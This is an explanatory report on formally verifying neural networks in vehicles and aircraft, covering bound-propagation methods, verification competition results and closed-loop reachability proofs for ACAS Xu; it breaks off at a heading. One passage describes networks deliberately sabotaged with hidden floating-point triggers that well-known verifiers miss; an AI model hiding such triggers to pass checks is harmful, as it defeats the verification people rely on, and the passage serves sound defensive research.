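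A tool checks only the formula it receives, and people make mistakes when they write formulas. One of the NASA examples is a requirement that a taxiing aircraft should very rarely turn more than 35 degrees off course. The formal version beside it reverses the inequality, so it requires the aircraft to be almost never within 35 degrees of its course. The report presents these examples to illustrate FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic and simulates the result so that users can catch such errors.

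A correctly written formula can still express the wrong requirement. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which they obtained an answer. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Another counterexample revealed a real mismatch between a network and the table it was supposed to reproduce, and they planned to retrain the network. In both cases the verification tool could show only that the network violated the formula, and people had to decide which one to change.

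Preconditions and postconditions also make it possible to connect components. An assume-guarantee contract attaches to each component an assumption A about what it receives and a guarantee G about what it delivers. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. The braking car needs three contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | The obstacle is stationary and in view; light and weather are within the permitted ranges | The estimate is at most 6.7 m too high |
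| Controller | Estimates arrive without a gap | It commands full braking within 0.1 s of the estimate reaching 50 m |
| Brakes | The road is dry | The car slows at 6 m/s² from 0.4 s after the command |

If the speed is at most 20 m/s and all the assumptions hold, the car stops in time. The true distance is at least 43.3 m when the estimate reaches 50 m, and the car travels at most 10 m during the two delays and 33.3 m while braking. Each component's team can check its own row. If the developers retrain the network, they have to recheck only the first row. They can also replace the network with one whose contract assumes less or guarantees more, such as one that is accurate to 5 m and works in heavier rain. Engineers say the new contract refines the old one.

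Contracts give no protection when their assumptions are false, because by definition a component then satisfies its contract whatever it does. In thick fog, the network could report 500 m for an obstacle 20 m away without breaking its contract, so something else has to detect the fog. The guarantee in the first row also refers to the true distance, which the network never receives. A perception contract deals with this by specifying which estimates are acceptable for each true state of the vehicle.

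A contract can sometimes cover a group of components even when one of them has no guarantee. In the system that Vin and colleagues studied, a car takes the median of distance measurements from a radar, a laser sensor, and a camera with a learned model. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, but nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy. If two of the three measurements are within the error limit, the median is too, so the perception system has a provable contract for wide vehicles in clear weather. Vin and colleagues tested the remaining conditions in simulation. When contracts hold only with some probability, their chances of failure add up, so two contracts that each hold with 99% probability together guarantee only 98%.

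### When nobody can write the specification

All of this assumes that engineers can say what a correct output is. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) questions whether they can. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, assumes that developers specify each component's behaviour completely and check every stage of the design against that specification. A training set cannot replace the specification because it is always incomplete. A complete specification may not even be possible for perception tasks such as recognising a pedestrian. There is evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that people also need examples. This is also why developers use machine learning for these tasks, since a programmer could code the rules directly if somebody could write down what a pedestrian looks like.

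Salay and colleagues conclude that the standard should drop its requirement for complete specifications of such components and call for partial ones where possible. Their example is that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) notes that ordinary software verification also relies on partial specifications. For example, a program that dereferences a null pointer is faulty, whatever its purpose.

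The height rule is weak, though. It can expose objects that the detector wrongly calls pedestrians, such as a lamp post, but not pedestrians that the detector misses, which is the more dangerous error. No rule of the form "every pedestrian has property P" can catch that error, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every such rule.

Many researchers instead use labelled examples and require the classification to stay the same in a small neighbourhood of each one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data as specification" and criticises it as a limitation of every verification method built on it. A pedestrian who does not closely resemble anyone in the reference images falls outside all the neighbourhoods, so the specification does not constrain how that pedestrian is classified.

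*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network to represent a concept such as "stop sign". The property might then require the driving network to slow the car down whenever the second network recognises a stop sign. Regulators or testing bodies could supply such reference networks. Using a reference network makes the property precise enough to verify, but nobody has a specification for that network either. If both networks overlook a stop sign covered in stickers, the property still holds even though the car does not slow down.

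The strongest reply is that safety often depends on a physical quantity rather than on a concept such as "pedestrian". The braking car needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, whatever that obstacle is. If the network misses a pedestrian 40 m away and outputs 80 m, the distance to the wall behind, the estimate is 40 m too high and violates the 6.7 m limit. The error bound therefore covers missed pedestrians without defining them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes a related proposal, in which a conventional program separates objects from empty space to avoid collisions and a learned classifier identifies the objects.

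This reply works for braking but not for everything a driver does. A pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road, while a post of the same size at the same distance will not. A car that measures only distances must treat them alike, so it will either slow down for every post or pass pedestrians too fast. Bensalem and colleagues consider an error rate relatively straightforward to specify for object detection, and this rate would at least measure how often the car misclassifies one as the other. However, counting errors requires labelled images, and someone has to decide what the labels should be.

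Before anyone can measure the error in a distance estimate, they have to decide what counts as an obstacle. A concrete block does, a drifting plastic bag probably does not, and whether a cardboard box does depends on what is inside. Two teams that label such cases differently will measure different errors for the same network.

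## How can a network be proved to stay within its output bounds?

A proof that the outputs stay within Y for every input in X has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of arithmetic. Verification tools do this by working on whole sets of inputs at once and computing a set that encloses the outputs. If that set doesn't fit inside Y, either the network violates the property or the set is larger than it needs to be. Most of the research is about telling these two cases apart without too much computation.

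Researchers developed most of the methods for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLU units. Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and gets a number z. It then outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

so positive sums pass unchanged and negative ones become 0. Without this kink at 0, the whole network would collapse into one large weighted sum. If z keeps the same sign for every input in X, the unit is stable and easy to handle, because it either copies its sum throughout or outputs 0 throughout. The hard units are the unstable ones, which are on for some inputs in X and off for others.

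A network with two unstable units is enough to show how the methods work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. A person can see that y is the gap between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. A verification tool must establish the limit from the weights alone.

### Interval propagation

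The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same steps give the same range for h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the property.

The looseness arises because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. It allows both to equal 1, but h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ = 1 requires the opposite. Smaller boxes reduce the error. Cutting the square of inputs into four equal boxes and repeating the calculation in each gives:

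| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

No box allows more than 1, and the boxes cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 1.5.

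Splitting takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving every input range produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. It produces a 925-digit number of boxes for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 input values.

### Bounds that keep track of dependence

Linear relaxation avoids much of the splitting by keeping the inputs in the formulas. This is the approach of CROWN and the methods built on it. For an unstable unit whose sum z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the tool encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

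αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the property in one pass. The lower bound depends on the slopes. With α = 1 for h₁ and α = 0 for h₂, the result is y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the inputs cancel and leave y ≥ 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation method similar to the one used to train networks.

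The lines still leave slack. Where x₁ = x₂, the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 1. A further layer would start from that wider range, and the slack tends to grow with depth.

Zonotopes achieve a similar effect by describing sets with shared symbols. The tool writes x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where each e can be anything from −1 to 1. The subtraction is then exact, and each ReLU adds a new symbol to cover its own approximation error:

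h₁ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

h₂ = 0.25 − 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₄

In the sum, e₁ and e₂ cancel. What remains is y = 0.5 + 0.25e₃ + 0.25e₄, which lies between 0 and 1.

Star sets add linear constraints to the symbols, so a tool can split a set exactly where a unit switches on. In the example, one piece has x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁ − x₂, the other has x₁ ≤ x₂ and y = x₂ − x₁, and both calculations are exact. However, the number of pieces can double at every unstable unit. Exact splitting lets a tool such as Vanderbilt University's NNV compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property. This is more useful than a single counterexample to an engineer who wants to know how far to shrink the input region.

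### Exact encodings and branch and bound

Engineers can also hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. For each unstable unit they introduce a switch a, which is 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0, so these constraints reproduce ReLU exactly. A mixed-integer solver then searches for the largest y over all inputs and all settings of the switches. Two switches have four settings, and the maximum is 1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reluplex, which first verified the ACAS Xu networks, takes a related approach. It uses a satisfiability solver extended with arithmetic to handle the on and off cases logically.

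Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with exact case analysis. The tool usually starts by searching for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the property. If the property in the example were "at most 0.9", the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample. If the tool finds none, it computes a quick bound over the whole region. If that bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem in two, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. It can split an input range, as in the four boxes, or split on a unit, with one case for the unit being on and one for it being off. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. For images, tools normally split on units, and an extension called β-CROWN incorporates the resulting conditions into the linear bounds. Graphics processors can handle many parts at the same time.

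A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN once without splitting, and stops if they fail. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, while three tools that use splitting settled all of them.

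### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and it is sound if it never answers "true" for a false property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true property. A single pass of interval propagation is sound but incomplete, as the loose range of 0 to 2 showed. A search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound. Completeness alone is therefore worth little for safety, while a sound verifier that often answers "unknown" wastes time but gives no false assurance.

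Katz and colleagues proved that the problem that methods must solve to be both sound and complete is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An algorithm that solved it quickly for every such network could also solve many other hard problems quickly, and no such algorithm is known. One set of competition questions encodes logical formulas as small networks, so that a violating input exists only if the formula has a solution. In the worst case, the work doubles with every unstable unit, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off.

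Actual running times are far below this, because many units are stable over a limited region and good bounds rule out many combinations at once. In 2017, the ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

### The verification competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of questions, or benchmark, gets 100.

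In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues received entries from eight teams, one of which withdrew, and used 25 benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 edition had 13 tools from eleven teams and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions. Participants had voted 24 of these benchmarks, with 3,373 questions, into the main track. The leading tools there were:

| Tool | Main method | Score (of 2,400) | Questions settled | Wrong answers |
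|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation, branch and bound | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | a mixture of most methods above | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | satisfiability solving with bounds | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1 |

The most surprising entry is Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came within 3% of the winner, which builds on years of published research.

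The winner settled 94% of the main-track questions, but the rate varies a great deal between benchmarks. These are its results on six of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
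| CIFAR-100, small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly limited to ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner had no difficulty with the largest network, partly because some of its properties allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained unresolved. Transformers contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU, and the question setters had removed the questions that a plain CROWN-like method could prove. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The percentages therefore show how tools compare on chosen questions, but not how likely a developer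 is to obtain a proof for a new component.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A false proof, or wrong "true", is the most dangerous result a verifier can produce, and the competition's scores partly hide such errors. A tool cannot score below zero on a benchmark, so NeuralSAT lost at most 100 points for 86 wrong answers about one set of sentence classifiers. The organisers also count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less harmful. Most of the wrong answers in 2026 (955 of 1,135) came from one unfinished tool, Agate, whose developer reported a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

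False proofs are hard to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this with counterexamples that its designers built in and hid from the usual search methods. In the 2025 results, α,β-CROWN received credit for refuting all 50 of its properties, while CORA received credit for proving 18 of them and NeuralSAT for proving 12. Contradictory answers could both receive credit because the counterexamples were so close to the limit that rounding decided whether they counted. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by no more than 10⁻⁶, those 30 proofs became errors, and wrong answers in the main track rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox, which gave 437 of the 495 wrong answers, estimates output ranges from samples, so its "true" results are not proofs.

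The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, it still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof, so contradictory answers can both score in borderline cases. False proofs may go unnoticed in benchmarks with few counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly every question with a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

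Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a "true" verdict currently means trusting the tool's code. The organisers want tools to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. For large networks, NNV and its successor n2v can already use conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee, weaker than a proof.

### Arithmetic on the deployed hardware

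Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers normally run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. Precision can also change the result, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

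*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that such errors could invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász and colleagues later hid sums like these inside a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each sum acts as a detector that makes the network misclassify when it runs at a certain precision or adds in a certain order. One of their networks, run with PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% when given one image at a time. Ten configurations of well-known verifiers all missed the detector for precision and the hardest of the three detectors for order, although the latter was never triggered in the eight environments tested.

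These networks are sabotaged, and honest training is unlikely to produce anything like them. For an ordinary network, developers can reasonably respond by proving a tighter bound than the requirement. If the requirement is y ≤ 1.5 and the proof gives y ≤ 1, rounding errors would have to shift the output by more than 0.5 to violate the requirement. But the developers then need evidence that rounding errors are smaller than this margin. They can't assume this when someone else supplied the weights, because the supplier may have sabotaged the network.

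A more complete remedy is possible for vehicles and aircraft, where engineers control the hardware. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is sound for the deployed network if both use the same fixed order of operations, precision and rounding. Engineers can also convert the network to fixed-point or integer arithmetic, where rounding errors are easier to bound. Both remedies tie the proof to one implementation, so a new processor or software library may require a new proof.

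### How much of the input region a proof covers

Many of the competition's image questions test only whether a network's answer stays the same for images close to one picture. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, covers indoor photographs from a camera that moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions. No robot holds its camera that still, so these proofs give almost no information about what the network does as the robot crosses a room.

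Adding more pictures doesn't close the gap. Suppose a tool proves that a network is robust around each of 10,000 images, where each image has 3,072 values and every value can change by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. Together the proofs cover less than one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of all possible inputs. This figure exaggerates the problem because most possible inputs are meaningless noise, but the next real photograph will almost certainly fall outside every region the proofs cover. Such results are better understood as a measurement of how often the network is robust on images like the test set, not as a bound for daylight driving.

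The objection is much weaker for components with few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. The cersyve benchmark goes further and tests whether properties hold everywhere in a bounded set of vehicle states, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 of its questions, half of them with proofs. Its networks contain a model of the system's motion as well as the learned parts, so verifying them is close to closed-loop verification. Sasaki et al. describe a complementary competition on that subject.

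### Training networks that are easier to verify

The difficulty of a proof depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The example network could equally have used one ReLU unit and a direct connection from the inputs:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂).

The function is the same, but interval propagation now gives a range of −1 to 3 instead of 0 to 2. The four boxes no longer prove the property either, because the computed limit is 2 in the box with x₁ above 0.5 and x₂ below 0.5.

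Developers can train a network so that its output bounds are easier to prove. In certified training, the algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs for inputs near each training example. It then penalises the network for the worst output those bounds allow, as well as for its actual mistakes. This favours weights for which bounds that are quick to compute are also tight.

Training a network so that its bounds can be proved makes it much less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stays correct on 66.0% when every pixel value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures are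 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same images correctly.

Certified training doesn't remove the need for heavy computation either. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Widening the first CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the proved share to 60.3%, while unfinished attempts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Unfinished attempts rose by more than the proved share fell, so it is unclear from these figures whether the wider network is less robust or only harder to verify.

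## Does a proof about the component make the whole system safe?

A proof about a component covers a single pass from input to output. In a moving vehicle, the component runs thousands of times, and each output changes the next input. Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that requirements for a network alone usually concern its outputs, while requirements for the closed loop concern the machine's states, such as the car's position.

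### How a true property can coexist with a crash

Suppose a network steers a car by moving it sideways once a second, and engineers have proved that every movement is within 0.1 m of the correct one. Whether the car stays in its lane depends on what "correct" means. If it means following the direction of the road, the correct movement on a straight road is always zero. A network that moves the car 0.1 m to the left every second then stays within the proved bound, but after ten seconds the car is 1 m from the centre of the lane. If "correct" means moving halfway back to the centre, the same bound eventually keeps the car within about 0.2 m of the centre, because each movement also corrects half of the offset left by earlier errors.

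Katz and colleagues proved a head-on property for ACAS Xu, but the turn it guarantees comes too late to restore 500 ft of separation. The property also covers only one advisory, and the network may issue a different one a second later.

### Following the loop forwards

Forward reachability analysis computes every state the system can get into. It begins with a set R₀ of starting states and repeats

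R_{t+1} = { F(x, N(x)) : x in R_t },

where N is the network and F gives the next state from the current state and the network's command. If none of the sets up to R_T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps.

In the lane example, let x be the car's offset from the centre and u the sideways movement, and suppose the car crosses the lane marking at an offset of 1 m. The useful version of the property is |u + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1, so the next offset is

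x + u = 0.5x + e, where |e| ≤ 0.1.

A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.6 m after one step, 0.4 m after two and 0.3 m after three.

Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute larger ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a tool records only that the offset is between −1 and 1 m and that the movement is between −0.6 and 0.6 m. Adding the two ranges gives −1.6 to 1.6 m. This includes the case where the car is 1 m too far right and the network steers it another 0.6 m to the right, which this network never does. Even if the property held at every offset, repeating the calculation would give a limit of 2.5 m after two steps and 69 m after ten, while the real car stays in its lane.

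As in single-network proofs, better tools track how the command depends on the state and can split the starting set. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe the machine's motion with polynomials plus an error range.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of the latest closed-loop verification competition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. These are some of the outcomes:

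| Task | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car that brakes | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Flying a quadrotor to a set height | 5 s | Two tools proved it; JuliaReach did so only for a starting region 100 times narrower in each direction |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | CORA proved it for a starting region 40% as wide in each direction |
| Docking a spacecraft | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting region; JuliaReach did so with the range of starting speeds halved |

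In simulations the docking spacecraft seemed stable, but the set of states that CORA computed "explodes over time". The organisers attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a speed limit equal to a small fixed value plus an amount proportional to the distance from the other spacecraft. The requirement is nonlinear in the positions and velocities that the tools track, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. For the cart, the organisers suspect that the difficulty comes from the controller acting every 0.02 seconds, which means a tool has to pass its sets through the network 500 times to cover ten seconds.

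None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, far smaller than the image classifiers that tools can analyse in isolation. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the set of solved problems barely changed. The training method made a larger difference on one task, in which a robot drives around an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of inputs rather than single points.

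*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, slightly overstates the problem when it says that this compounding of errors fundamentally limits closed-loop verifiers to finite periods. In the lane example, all the offsets after one step lie inside the starting set, so the same argument applies to every later step. When the computed sets keep growing, however, a tool can't use this argument, and a proof that covers five seconds doesn't guarantee safety in the sixth.

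### Searching backwards from the collision

An analyst can also start from the unsafe states and ask which earlier states lead to them. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) distinguishes two sets of earlier states. The backward reachable set contains every state from which some permitted command leads to an unsafe state. The backprojection set contains only those from which the network's own command does. For example, the state of a car 3 m from a wall is in the backward reachable set of a collision, since accelerating would cause one. It is in the backprojection set only if the network would drive the car into the wall.

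Whether an approximate set may be too large or too small depends on the target. For a collision, the set must contain every state that leads to it, but may also contain states that don't. For a goal, such as a parking space, the set must contain only states that lead there, but may omit some of them.

Tracing backwards from an obstacle can prove a vehicle safe when tracing forwards from its starting region can't. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example in which a vehicle passes an obstacle. The forward sets are large enough to touch the obstacle, so they can't prove that the vehicle is safe, but the backward sets never touch the starting region, which proves that it is.

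The backward calculation is awkward for neural networks because they have no simple inverse. For example, a ReLU unit outputs 0 for every negative sum, so an output of 0 does not identify the sum that produced it. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm solves the problem directly. Its method finds the smallest and largest earlier values of each state variable that are consistent with the network and the target. These values form a box that contains the whole backprojection set.

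### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

Bak and Tran used a backward search to test whether ACAS Xu prevents collisions, which most earlier proofs about its networks had not addressed. They assumed conditions that favour the system, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, also at constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions is not safe.

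They avoided inverting the networks by rounding the aircraft's state before passing it to them. In the coarsest version, they rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. States that round to the same values form a cell and produce the same network input, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

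The search starts from the states in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart with no vertical separation. Only relative position matters, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east. The coarse grid divides these unsafe states into 1,267,200 cases. For each case the algorithm

1. takes the advisory in force during the last second and computes exactly which states one second earlier would lead to the case under that advisory;
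2. runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set and discards the states in which they would have given a different advisory;
3. repeats both steps from the states that remain.

If no states remain, that case cannot occur. If the search gets back to a separation of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a normal encounter to a near collision. The search cannot miss such a path in the rounded system, because at each step it keeps every state the path could have come from.

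A path in the rounded system might not exist in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each candidate failure without rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart, they halved one rounding step and searched again. They proved that this process must end with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real failure of the original.

Over the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran's method usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one failure, the aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear, and the two end up 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

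In another, more worrying failure, a fast intruder approaches from behind a slow aircraft that is already moving out of the intruder's path. The network turns the slow aircraft back into that path, causing a near collision that would not have happened without the system. Comparing total collisions with and without the system can hide such cases, because the system may prevent more collisions than it causes.

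A third failure, with an intruder at only 390 ft/s, probably comes from how the inputs represent direction. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, its bearing jumps from −π to π, although it has hardly moved, and the advice switches from weak left to strong right.

#### A smaller range that is safe

Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried requiring the aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With positions rounded to 250 ft and speeds to 50 ft/s, the search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision. This proved the rounded system safe at those aircraft speeds for every permitted intruder speed and direction.

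The proof failed again between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and refining the grid revealed a failure of the original system at 964.1 ft/s. The aircraft passed 498.5 ft apart, 1.5 ft less than the 500 ft limit. The lower end of the safe range must therefore be above 964.1 ft/s, but the results do not show whether it is below 1,000 ft/s.

The failed proof had shown where to look for a safe operating range, and the next proof established it. The range is of little practical use because few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 ft/s, which is about 1,100 km/h and faster than an airliner cruises. At lower speeds, something else, such as the original table, would have to provide the protection.

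The proof of safety above 1,000 ft/s also covers only an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not the fielded product. It holds only with rounding, since the original network's advice can change within a cell. Designers could include the rounding in the deployed system, which Bak and Tran consider attractive for certification because the result behaves like a large lookup table. Bak and Tran also checked the separation between aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s cross a circle 1,000 ft wide in less than half a second, so a near collision could in principle occur between checks. Enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would solve this problem.

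#### What random simulation missed

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. They found an average of 17 near collisions per batch in the 100 batches with the aircraft at the same altitude, but only 0.07 per batch in the 100 where the vertical separation was closing. A team that ran only one batch of the second kind would most likely have seen no near collisions.

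The simulations also gave a misleading picture of which speeds are dangerous:

| Most extreme near collision found | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude, fastest own aircraft | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Same altitude, slowest intruder | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Vertical separation closing, fastest own aircraft | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An engineer with only the simulations might have set a minimum speed of 500 ft/s, and none of the 300 million runs would have contradicted it.

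The backward search also took less computation than an earlier proof. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, then relaxed the limits on acceleration and turn rate until the proof failed. Verifying the horizontal system took 227 processor-hours at one fixed pair of speeds. For the same speeds and larger networks, Bak and Tran needed 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. Unlike theirs, the older method can account for sensor error and pilot delay.

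### Sets that the system never leaves

An invariant set gives a guarantee with no time limit. A set S proves that a system is safe if it meets three conditions:

- every starting state is in S;
- no unsafe state is in S;
- for every x in S, the next state F(x, N(x)) is also in S.

The argument is by induction. The system starts in S, and if it is in S at one step, it is in S at the next, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the lane example, S can be all offsets up to 1 m, because the next offset is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6 m. The analyst has to examine only one step, so approximation errors do not build up.

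Finding S is the difficult part. A smaller set is not necessarily invariant. Offsets up to 0.1 m are all safe, but they do not form an invariant set because the car can move from 0.1 m to 0.15 m. In this example the limit has to be at least 0.2 m.

From any state in a controlled invariant set, some permitted command keeps the system inside the set, but a particular network may choose a different command. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest such set for systems whose motion is described by a physical model with a neural network correcting it. The method divides the infinitely many possible commands into a finite number of groups. All commands in a group give the same verification result, so testing one from each group is enough.

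#### Safe regions for ACAS X

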